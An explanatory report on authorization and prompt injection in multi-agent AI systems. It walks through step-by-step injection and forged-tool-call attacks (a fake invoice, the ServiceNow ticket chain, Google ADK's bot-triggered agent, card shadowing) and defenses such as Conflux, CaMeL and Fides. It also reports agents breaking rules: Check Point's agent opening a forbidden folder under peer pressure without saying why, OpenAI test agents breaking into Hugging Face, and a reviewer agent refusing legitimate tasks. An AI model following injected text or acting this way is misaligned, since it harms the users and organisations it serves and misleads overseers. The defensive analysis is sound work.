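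Suppose the orchestrator uses A2A to ask the finance agent for Dana's refund. No standard field in the task identifies Dana or the orchestrator. As *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains, A2A leaves identity to the credentials attached to the web request. A2A's 2025 specification requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request, but the caller obtains its credentials outside the protocol.

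A2A's guide for companies recommends basing authorization on the authenticated identity, which could be that of the user, the calling program or both. The credentials that the two agents' developers chose therefore determine what the finance agent can find out about Dana.

| What the orchestrator sends | What the finance agent can verify | Can it apply Dana's €100 limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A key that identifies the orchestrator | The orchestrator is calling | No |
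| The same key, with Dana's name in the task's custom data | The orchestrator is calling and claims to act for Dana | Only if it trusts the orchestrator's claim |
| A token issued for Dana | Dana is the user | Yes, if it has the rule |

All three are compatible with A2A.

Version 1.0 requires an authorization check on every operation, based on what the caller is allowed to access. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of a request to list tasks, which returns only those the caller may see. But if the orchestrator uses the same key for all users, their requests all reach the finance agent as coming from one caller, so the orchestrator itself has to keep Dana from reading or cancelling Omar's tasks.

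The finance agent can also pause a task to request more credentials, such as for access to another system. The orchestrator might then get a token from Omar and pass it on. A2A doesn't govern how the orchestrator gets the token, so how much the finance agent could spend would depend on how tightly the payments company had restricted the token.

The orchestrator also needs to check that it has reached the right agent. In shadowing, an attack described by the Agentic AI Foundation, Rex publishes a copy of the finance agent's card with only the web address changed. An orchestrator that trusted the copy would send Rex its task, along with any bearer token in the request. Version 1.0 lets agents sign their cards, which would expose the change if the orchestrator checked the signature against a signer it trusted. A valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it, but not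 that the agent is safe.

### Three frameworks and one specification

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model, calls the tools it selects and passes work between agents. Dantuluri and Sundi compared three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) with MCP's July 2026 authorization rules. As in their broker tests, they assumed an attacker controlled the agent and asked what the default settings would still prevent.

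They considered four attacks: misusing an agent's legitimate permissions, reusing a stolen token, gaining permissions beyond the task, and exploiting a compromised sub-agent. They also drew up eight requirements for a secure system, such as narrowing permissions at each handoff and making access decisions outside the model.

| System | Method | Attacks prevented by default | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
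| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP, July 2026 | Read the specification | Reuse of a stolen token, in part | One fully, five in part |

In the LangGraph test, the script requested tool calls outside the agent's task, and the framework ran them. The other results come from reading code or a specification, so they depend more on the researchers' judgement.

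The grades for MCP are the least certain. The paper's table of frameworks lists MCP as having partial support for replacing keys and cancelling permissions, and none for audit logs. Its table of standards lists the opposite for all three. MCP supposedly meets one requirement in full, short-lived credentials, but the specification only recommends them.

The comparison also covers different kinds of software. The three frameworks run agents and aren't presented as authorization systems, whereas MCP governs the connection to a tool. A company could use LangGraph for Dana's agent and still have the refund server check every call. The result matters more when a developer gives an agent a tool that runs with the agent's own credentials, because by default the framework checks nothing between the model and the tool.

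Dantuluri and Sundi report that Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All could restrict which tools an agent might use, but none checked each call's arguments by default. A developer could give Dana's agent a refund tool or withhold it, but the default settings would treat an €80 refund and a €5,000 refund the same.

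### Tool calls the model never made

A framework normally runs a tool because the model returned an instruction with the tool's name and arguments. In August 2026, the security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel. According to The Hacker News (2026), the software accepted data formatted as a tool call without checking that the model had produced it.

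In several of the attacks the model never ran, so instructions such as "never refund more than €100" had no effect. The conditions differed from product to product, and an attacker could reach only the tools connected to the agent.

Amazon's flaw was in AgentCore, a service that runs agents for customers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that a logged-in user could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the service might run it directly. If the finance agent had run on this service, Dana could have submitted a tool call for €5,000, and the model would have had no chance to refuse it. AWS now rejects tool calls supplied by the caller.

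On 5 August, The Hacker News found a similar shortcut still in the code of Strands, the open-source library that the researchers say AgentCore uses. AWS had responded by telling developers, in its documentation, not to let callers shape the message history that the library reads. An application is exposed only if it lets untrusted people shape that history.

Google's Agent Development Kit lets developers require human approval before a sensitive tool runs. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could alter the session's history could forge this approval. The kit didn't check that the approval matched the original call, that the tool needed approval or that the agent had the tool. If large refunds needed Omar's approval, Rex could have forged it.

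Google added all three checks in version 2.5.0. It also fixed a second flaw in that version, in an optional mode for resuming work, by rejecting tool calls inside users' messages. The first fix still relies on the history containing a genuine record of the original call.

Vercel's flaws affected two packages that run coding agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine untrusted code. A relay outside the sandbox gave the agent access to tools, some of which could look up secrets or deploy software. The relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper program. The relay was checking its immediate caller, but it identified the caller by text that malicious code in the sandbox could copy.

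Vercel removed that test. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the relay now requires a short-lived, one-time authorization that matches the tool and input in a call it has observed the model make. A malicious program can no longer get a tool to run just by imitating the helper. The published advisories don't address whether anyone exploited any of these flaws in a real system before the companies fixed them.

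The repairs again require calls to come from the model, but they don't check what Dana is entitled to. If Dana or text in a customer's email prompts the finance agent's model to request a €5,000 refund, the call passes Vercel's new test because it comes from the model. The refund tool or the payments service still has to enforce the €100 limit.

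## Language-model agents that act on what they read

A tool call can carry out a stranger's instruction even when it really comes from the model. Most programs keep instructions and data apart. A compiler, for example, takes its output file's name and the source code as separate arguments, so a comment in the code can't change where the output goes. A language model instead receives its developer's rules, the user's request, the emails it opens and the results of earlier tool calls as text in a single context, which is the material it reads before producing its next output.

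*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* writes the choice of the next action like this:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*(· | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *f* is the model, *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of the agent's actions so far and their results, and *M*ₜ is its memory. The symbol ~ means that the model samples the action *a*ₜ, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. An email the agent has opened is part of *Tr*ₜ₋₁, so it can influence the action just as the prompt can, even though the email's author never called the agent.

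Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content causes an agent to act with the user's authority. Their example is a company's email inbox. The company has to protect it from people who shouldn't read it, but anyone who knows the address can send text to it.

### How an invoice becomes a payment

Suppose Rex emails Dana's company an invoice for €4,800, payable to his own account, for work he never did. He adds that the accounts department has approved it and that it needs to be paid today.

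1. Omar asks the orchestrator to summarise the morning's email. The orchestrator checks Omar's login, which is genuine.
2. The orchestrator reads Rex's note, treats it as an instruction and asks the finance agent to pay €4,800. The finance agent checks that the orchestrator is calling, and it is.
3. The finance agent calls the payments service, which checks that the finance agent may pay €4,800. It may, so the service pays Rex.

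Each check gives a correct answer about the caller. Rex isn't on any list of callers because all he did was send an email.

The table shows how the payments service would decide under each of the rules described so far. In the last column, Omar has asked for something broader.

| What the service checks | Omar asked for a summary | Omar asked the agents to pay whatever is due |
|---|---|---|
| The immediate caller | Pays | Pays |
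| The originating principal | Pays: Omar's limit is €10,000 | Pays |
| Direct permission for every party | Refuses: the orchestrator has no account | Refuses, and would refuse a genuine invoice too |
| Continuity from what Omar's request may cause | Refuses: the request covers only reading email | Pays: the request covers invoices |
| A permission sent with the request | Refuses: Omar sent no permission to pay | Pays, unless the permission names the payee |

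The last two rules stop the payment in the first case because Omar's request had nothing to do with money. In the second case he did ask for payments, and the right answer depends on whether the company owes Rex anything, which none of these rules tests.

### Asking for too much, and being read

Rex's invoice and Dana's €5,000 refund both lead to a payment the company doesn't want, but they need different remedies. Dana logged in and made a request, so the system can look up her limit and compare it with the amount. Rex made no request; Omar did, and he is allowed to pay €4,800. Lowering Omar's limit would reduce the loss but wouldn't prevent the attack.

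*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* treats the two as different kinds of prompt injection. In an indirect injection, the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. In a direct injection, an authorised user's prompt conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the developer's rules. Dana would be attempting a direct injection if she told the finance agent to ignore her €100 limit.

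The definition of an indirect injection needs its second condition because agents often should act on text from strangers, such as a real supplier's invoice asking for payment. To apply the definition, a system would have to know which text led to an action, where that text came from and what the user wanted. The paper calls the functions that would supply this information "oracles" and notes that perfect versions may not exist, since the system has to infer the answers from the behaviour of a neural network.

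An employee who writes something for a colleague's agent to read is also outside that agent's chain of requests, even if the company knows who he is.

### Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI assistant that Meta had introduced to help locked-out users. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the attackers asked the assistant to change the email address on someone else's account and then requested a password reset. They also disguised their location to match the owner's.

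The attackers made these requests themselves, so this was the same kind of failure as Dana's €5,000 refund. The assistant was the deputy, and the attackers used its ability to have reset links sent. Meta told regulators, in a notice quoted by SecurityWeek, that the tool had "functioned as intended". Meta blamed a bug "in a separate code path" that kept the system from properly checking whether the email address belonged to the account.

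The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected. The true number may be lower, because Meta's count may include owners who reset their own passwords. According to Meta's notice, attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Engadget had initially reported that accounts with it were also vulnerable.

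Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the reset links and reset the affected passwords. If Meta's account of the bug is right, ordinary code could have stopped the attack by comparing two email addresses, regardless of how easily the assistant's model could be manipulated.

### A help-desk ticket at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run services such as IT help desks. Its Now Assist agents can find other agents and delegate tasks to them. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at AppOmni, a security company that sells a monitoring product for these agents, showed how a user with few privileges could exploit this delegation.

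Costello created a user who could file help-desk tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, the agent called on a second agent that could edit records. The two agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one Costello had filed, where his user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

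The administrator started the chain, and by default the agents ran with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's access lists would have stopped the low-ranking user from reading the confidential ticket, but they allowed the administrator to read it. An originator check therefore let the attack through even though it worked correctly. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

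According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks. By default, agents published to the same channel join one team and can find each other. AppOmni advises customers to put agents with different duties in separate teams and to require a person's approval before powerful tools run.

### One agent starts another at Google

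Google's Agent Development Kit has a public code repository on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". In mid-2026, one agent there read new issues and posted an analysis of them. A more powerful agent, which wrote code to fix an issue, ran only when an owner, member or collaborator of the project posted a particular command.

Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, showed how an outsider could start the second agent:

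1. The outsider opens an issue containing text that leads the first agent to post the command.
2. The first agent posts it from an account called adk-bot, which is a collaborator on the project.
3. The system checks who posted the command, finds a collaborator and starts the second agent.
4. The second agent reads the same issue, which can also contain instructions for it.

The second agent had adk-bot's access token and credentials for Google's cloud services. A filter limited its command line to two programs, but one of them could launch others. Lisichkin, of the security company Pillar Security, ran his own code on the machine and copied the token.

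The system relied on an immediate-caller check, and adk-bot passed it. Only human collaborators could give the command until Google gave an account with the same level of access to an agent that reads strangers' text.

Google removed both agents' workflows, along with a third, in a patch dated 9 June 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) notes that the researchers' demonstrations do not show that anyone actually attacked the project. The public record also does not establish how much damage the credentials could have done. Pillar recommends separate identities for bots, narrower tokens and a start signal that untrusted text can't produce.

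### Whether agents obey each other more readily

The ServiceNow and Google attacks both depended on one agent triggering another. This is partly by design. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a hierarchy in which sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independent verification. A compromised agent passes an attack on in its ordinary messages, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agents' private channels. In one experiment the survey cites, a single doctored image shown to one agent spread to more than a million others.

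It is less clear whether models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), models played a game in which they could send money to a partner, and most sent more when told the partner was human. This early evidence suggested that models trust people more than other agents, but sending money in a game isn't the same as following an instruction, and the models tested are now old.

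*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models would run a malicious command when another agent asked them to. Every model tested ran it, even though the request was not disguised. To isolate the effect of trust between agents, the experiment kept the agent's structure and its dealings with users and outside sources the same as in the paper's other attacks. The result doesn't show what share of such requests the models would obey, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

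The agent that acted on forged approvals in the test by Safin and colleagues didn't use a language model, so the result isn't evidence of such trust. It shows only what a program does if it never checks an approval.

The reviewing agent did use one. Forged approvals in documents never led the agent to approve an unsafe task, but they made it reject 49.1% of the legitimate ones. Using an extra model call to remove claims of approval beforehand cut these false refusals to 7.4%. The agent then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the independent check blocked all of them.

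Other agents can also influence an agent without asking it for anything. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes an experiment at the security company Check Point with an unnamed frontier model. The agent had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. It could also read a message board containing updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the experimenters, who ran each version of the experiment hundreds of times.

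| What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| Nothing to encourage it (first series) | 33% |
| Argued for opening it, offered reasons or called in a favour | 9–17% |
| Did not reverse course (second series) | 44% |
| Eight of them reversed course | 98% |

Arguments from teammates made the agent more cautious, but seeing teammates change course made it much less cautious. A filter that searched the board for instructions would have caught the less dangerous messages. The experimenters had adjusted the task to make the agent break the rule about half the time without any influence, so these rates don't measure how often agents break rules in normal work.

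According to Laurmaa, something similar happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared software cache. In one, an agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it."

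*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) placed the same unsafe instruction in different parts of an agent's environment. An agent using GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times more often when it appeared in a code project's documentation than in another location. In tasks that involved calling tools, the instruction's success rate ranged from 39.5% to 51.2% depending on its location, possibly because text that arrives later has more influence.

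None of these experiments gives a current model the same request from a user, a document and another agent in turn. The claim that agents trust other agents most therefore rests mainly on the 2025 result. The newer work suggests that the wording and position of a message may matter as much as who sent it.

### Whether better models will be enough

One response is to train models to rank their sources. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes a proposal to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from tools. A model that always followed this order would ignore Rex's note. But the paper cites a later experiment that found such rankings unreliable, because models gave more weight to signs of authority or expertise than to the formal order. Rex's claim that the accounts department has approved his invoice is a sign of authority.

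Stronger models are a reasonable cause for optimism. In the MasDrift office tasks, hierarchies of agents overstepped the user's restrictions far less often when a stronger model did the final work. The tasks involved no attacker, but an agent that reliably keeps to its user's request should also be harder for an attacker to divert.

Progress against attackers has been uneven. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) hid instructions in invisible characters and compared neutral wording with wording typical of attackers. The attackers' wording reduced compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Anthropic's Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but increased it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet. These percentages include runs in which the experimenters told the models how to decode the text. Without hints or tools, the models almost never complied.

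An attack that fails may also succeed after rewriting. In *Where You Inject Matters*, agents mostly ignored the injections that failed and seldom refused them explicitly. In Lisichkin's test copy of Google's system, the model also ignored his first attempt, but it followed a later one that looked like a routine step under the project's own guidelines. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

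Low failure rates matter less if attempts are cheap. If an email has probability *p* of misleading the agent and Rex sends *n* of them, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance is about 63% if the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure could raise it, and a company that blocks Rex after the first few emails could lower it much further.

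The alternative is to let the model propose an action and have a separate component decide whether to allow it. Google built a demonstration of this, described in Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026). A customer with a $149 order tells an AI support agent to refund $10,000. Google assumes that the customer might persuade the model, so a gateway between the agent and the database applies fixed rules, including a limit on the amount. An instruction in the model's prompt would be weaker, because an injection might override it and a model update might change how the model responds to it.

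The agent in Google's design also signs every change it makes to the database. The signature identifies the agent responsible and exposes later tampering, but it wouldn't stop a misled agent from signing a $10,000 refund. Safin and colleagues tested a similar weakness by giving their attacker the signing key. Signed approvals alone stopped none of the unsafe actions, while a separate policy that checked each action against a list of permitted ones stopped all of them.

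Outside checks can enforce only the rules somebody has written down. Google's gateway might not stop a customer from talking the agent into refunding the full $149 for an item that was never returned. For Rex's invoice, the company could require a matching purchase order and a bank account already on file, as a careful accounts department would without any AI. It's harder to write a rule that catches a customer who exaggerates a complaint in an email to get €95 instead of €80.

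The evidence favours keeping fixed limits outside the model and relying on its judgement only within them. A better model would make fewer mistakes within those limits and block less legitimate work than Safin and colleagues' suspicious reviewer did. But the company can't count on the model to report what influenced it. In Check Point's experiment, the agent opened the forbidden folder more than 400 times and never cited its teammates as a reason.

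## Checking everyone who influenced the action

The software around a language model can keep its own record of who wrote each thing the model read. The widest access rule uses that record. It treats those authors as parties to the action, along with the callers, and requires all of them to have permission. If *I* is the set of people and programs whose requests or information influenced an action *a*, and *P*(*u*, *a*) means that *u* may perform it, the rule is:

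allow if and only if *P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* ∈ *I*

This extends the check on every party in the chain to people who never called anything. Once an agent has read Rex's invoice, *I* contains Rex, and Rex isn't allowed to make payments from the company's account. The system doesn't have to determine whether his email contains an instruction or whether the model followed it.

### Biba's rule

The idea goes back to K. J. Biba's low-water-mark policy, from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Every program and file has an integrity level, which indicates how far the system can trust it. A program may read anything, but reading something less trusted lowers the program to the same level. *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks* (2016) writes this step as:

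*i*(*s*) ← min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*))

Here *i*(*s*) is the program's level and *i*(*o*) is the level of what it reads. Suppose the company's records have level 2, outside email has level 1, and only a program at level 2 may make payments. An agent that starts at level 2 and opens Rex's email drops to level 1 and can no longer pay anyone. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the rule to language models in this way. Abadi and Fournet's history-based check took away a program's rights when untrusted code ran, whereas Biba's rule does so when the program reads untrusted data.

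The agent would also drop to level 1 after opening a newsletter or an honest supplier's email. Researchers at Stony Brook University call this self-revocation, where a program loses privileges partway through its work and fails in ways its programmers never planned for.

How often this happens depends on what the system labels. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways to label an agent's memory. Giving a whole session the label of its least trusted input is safe, but one outside email lowers the label on everything the agent remembers from that session. Labelling each memory separately lets the agent do more, but the system has to work out which passages each memory came from. An attacker who obscures a memory's sources could get it recorded as more trustworthy than it is.

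A single level also can't express that Ben is a reliable source for customer records but has no business making payments.

### How Conflux builds the set

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, keep the names of everyone who contributed instead of reducing them to a level. Their system works like this:

1. It records the authors of every document, message and tool result.
2. When the agent reads something, the system adds its authors to the agent's set.
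3. Anything the agent produces inherits the whole set, so a summary of Rex's email still counts Rex as an author.
4. When the agent proposes an action, the system adds the authors of any important arguments, such as the payee.
5. The system looks up everyone in the resulting set, *D*, in the organisation's existing access lists. It allows the action only if all of them may perform it.

If the system can't identify who wrote something, it treats the whole set as unknown and refuses the action. Adding a person to *D* can remove permissions but never add any.

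The third step also prevents a simple form of laundering. If Omar copies Rex's text into a new document, the record for that document must name both Omar and Rex. Otherwise Rex would drop out of the set, and the agent could act on his text with Omar's permissions.

### Ava's request and Ben's report

In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava chooses the action and the record, and Ben's report supplies only the new value. Both influence the update, so Conflux allows it only if both have permission to update customer records.

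If Ben has that permission, Conflux allows the update. A stricter system that rejected every value from somebody else's document would have blocked it needlessly. If Ben may only write reports, Conflux refuses the update even if his report is accurate and Ava has read it.

Suppose instead that Ben's report contains an instruction to delete the record. Conflux blocks the deletion if either Ava or Ben lacks permission to delete records. If both have permission, Conflux's authority rule allows the deletion, even though Ava asked only for an update. The rule stops Ben from borrowing permissions he lacks, but it doesn't prevent him from misusing his own.

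### What the theorem assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action goes ahead unless everyone who influenced it may perform it, provided that five assumptions hold:

- **Mediation.** Every action with an outside effect goes through the check.
- **Accurate provenance.** The record includes everyone who influenced the model or the action, including anyone who chose which messages the model received.
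- **Conformance.** The software applies the rule as written.
- **Binding.** The action that runs is the one the system checked, and permissions are still current when it runs.
- **A known set.** *D* contains at least one principal and no unknown authors.

Accurate provenance means that *I* ⊆ *D*, so the recorded set leaves nobody out. The check ensures that everyone in *D* has permission, and therefore everyone in *I* does too.

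The theorem covers only kinds of action. Conflux checks amounts and recipients separately, so Dana's €100 limit would need its own rule. The theorem also doesn't cover messages or agents that delegate to other agents.

A second proof shows why the check has to use information from outside the model. Suppose an agent reads "mark this case as resolved" in two separate runs. Ben, who may update the record, wrote the sentence in the first run, and Rex, who may not, wrote it in the second. The text is identical, so a fixed rule that uses only that text and the user's request must give the same answer both times, either allowing Rex's update or refusing Ben's. A line in the text naming Ben as the author wouldn't help if Rex could write that line too.

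Permissions can't replace the model's judgement either. If Ava may both update and delete records, the access list doesn't show which she wants.

### What Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested

AgentDojo is a common benchmark for prompt injection. Agents carry out 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. Conflux's AgentDojo runs were read-only, so they do not test whether Conflux blocks harmful effects or how much useful work it would prevent.

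A separate test compared three ways of deciding whose permissions count, using 351 symbolic cases and no language model. In 208 of the cases, the task could be completed without breaking Conflux's rule. In another 48, checking too few people would let an attack through.

| Whose permissions count | Average size of the set | Achievable tasks refused | Attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester | 1.00 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
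| Everyone who might have written the data | 8.62 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who did contribute | 3.08 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Knowing the actual authors avoided all 35 refusals. But the rule permits all 208 tasks, so the zero in the last row does not include refusals of honest work that the rule forbids, such as Ava's update when Ben lacks permission.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes what the agent will do before it reads any untrusted data. It develops an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the process:

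1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice. It can't call tools or send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
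5. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or refuse it.

If Ava asks for an update, the program contains no deletion, so Ben's report can't cause one. CaMeL also doesn't require Ben to have permission to update records. The company's policy determines whether a value from his report is acceptable.

Untrusted data can still affect which planned steps run and what values they use. If Omar's program pays each invoice that is due, Rex can supply an invoice that appears to be due. Only the payment policy can then stop the money from going to him.

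### Fides labels what the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system built at Microsoft that stays closer to Biba. Fides labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the sources may read it. One policy permits consequential actions only if they are based on trusted information. Another permits sending a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

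The agent stores untrusted text in a variable so that it doesn't lose its trusted status as soon as it fetches an email. It can pass the variable to a tool or a quarantined model without reading the contents. Unlike CaMeL, Fides also lets the planning model read the variable and change its plan, but everything the model proposes after that counts as untrusted.

One compromise for simple questions, such as "does this email ask for a meeting?", is to restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A policy can then let the agent act on that answer. One bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions, but the attacker may still influence the answer.

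### Results on the benchmarks

With GPT-4o, attackers achieved their goals 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against Fides with its policies on. But when nobody was attacking, Fides completed only 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, compared with 98.8% and 93.3% for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policies completed only 37.5% and 20.0%, so hiding untrusted text recovered some of the loss. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file made the later payment untrusted.

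Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to Fides. Ordinary agents often need a person to approve every consequential action, but the comparisons counted their tasks as complete without counting the approvals. Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of Fides that tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. The results with GPT-5 were:

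| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with any approvals needed | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

These are averages over five runs without attacks. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve the legitimate actions and reject any that an attacker had caused. Prudentia also used more computing than Fides. With GPT-4o, an average banking task took about 22,600 input tokens with Prudentia and 7,700 with Fides.

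In later tests, CaMeL gave strong protection but left more tasks unfinished. In *AutoDojo* (2026), it completed between 26.3% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini, and at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL with its security policies on and found that it completed about 40% of tasks, while less than 1% of attacks succeeded. An adapted version in *SecureClaw* (2026) stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. These tests used different models and set-ups, so their results can't be used to rank CaMeL against Fides.

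CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) put CaMeL, without data policies, around every agent in a team and tested the team on multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### CaMeL between agents

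Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the team. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details. A database agent fetched the details, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator didn't change its plan, but it included the summary in its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, wrote a new plan and emailed the data out.

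This is authority laundering through a message. The orchestrator had recorded the text as untrusted, but the notification agent never received that record.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and passes such text as variables labeled with their source. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, averaged over five models. Protecting each agent separately reduced this to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL stopped every attack. However, multi-CaMeL lowered completion of the professional tasks by an average of 3.2 points more than separate protection did.

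### Harmless authors without permission

Conflux's rule would block much of the ordinary work at Dana's company. For example, a customer writes to complain, Dana asks for an €80 refund, and the agent reads the complaint to find the order number. The customer has now influenced the refund but isn't allowed to make payments, so Conflux blocks the refund. Dana has no account at the payments service either, so Conflux would need an access list of the actions each person is allowed to cause.

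Giving every customer permission to cause refunds would fix this case but remove most of the protection. The company could instead have ordinary software extract the order number and look up the amount in the company's own records. But the customer still chose the order, and accurate provenance has to include that influence.

### Influence that the record misses

The system must also correctly identify who wrote each message. If Rex can send email that appears to come from Omar, the system records Omar instead of Rex and the check passes.

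Someone can also influence an agent without writing anything. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an attacker who controls a message gateway. Suppose Omar sends "pay this supplier" and another manager replies "don't, we've already paid". The gateway delivers the first message and holds back the second. The record lists only Omar, who is allowed to make payments, so the agent pays the supplier a second time. The theorem doesn't apply because its provenance assumption has failed, but no one can tell that from the record.

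Complete provenance wouldn't prevent fraud by two permitted people working together. If Omar and another manager may each make payments, one can write a false invoice and the other can ask the agent to pay it, and everyone who influenced the payment will have had permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat collusion as a separate policy question. An ordinary accounting control, such as requiring a third person to confirm that the goods arrived, would make this fraud harder.

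### Rex's invoice again

Suppose a single agent reads the company's email and can make payments. Rex's false invoice for €4,800 arrives on the same morning as a real supplier's invoice. The table shows what happens if the model tries to make every payment requested in the emails.

| Rule | Rex's invoice, when Omar asked for a summary | Rex's invoice, when Omar asked the agent to pay what is due | The supplier's invoice, when Omar asked the agent to pay what is due |
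|---|---|---|---|
| Conflux | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses: the supplier may not make payments |
| CaMeL, with no policy on payees | Doesn't pay: the plan has no payment step | Pays | Pays |
| CaMeL, if the payee's account must be in the company's records | Doesn't pay | Refuses | Pays |
| Fides, if payment details must be trusted | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses until somebody vouches for the invoice |

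Conflux stops Rex in both cases, but it treats his invoice and the supplier's the same way because neither author may make payments. The third row gives the right result in every case because the company has added a fact it already had on file, the supplier's account.

Changing the order of work sometimes avoids a refusal. Omar might ask the agent to summarise the email and make an €80 refund that he has specified in full. Conflux refuses the refund if the agent reads the email first. If the agent makes the refund first, only Omar has influenced it, and the summary can follow. The agent could also read the email in a separate run whose results never reach the refund. Neither method works for the supplier's invoice, because the agent can't pay it without using what the supplier wrote.

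Omar's consent doesn't make Conflux allow that payment either, because Conflux can require consent in addition to permission, but not instead of it. Its design includes a way for Omar to grant the supplier one narrow right, such as the right to cause this payment, but the feature isn't switched on.

Prudentia does let the task go ahead if a person consents. Omar can endorse the invoice, which relabels it as trusted, or leave it untrusted and approve only the payment. Endorsement saves time when one document leads to many actions. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email lists ten jobs, and endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals.

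Endorsing a whole file at once relies on Omar reading it carefully. If he misses Rex's invoice in a file of ten, the agent can pay all ten without asking again. Approving each payment would give him another chance to catch it, but people who see many prompts start to approve them without looking. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the prompt show where the data came from, but leave its design to future work. For Rex's invoice, the prompt could show that the bank account came from an outside email and doesn't match any supplier on file.
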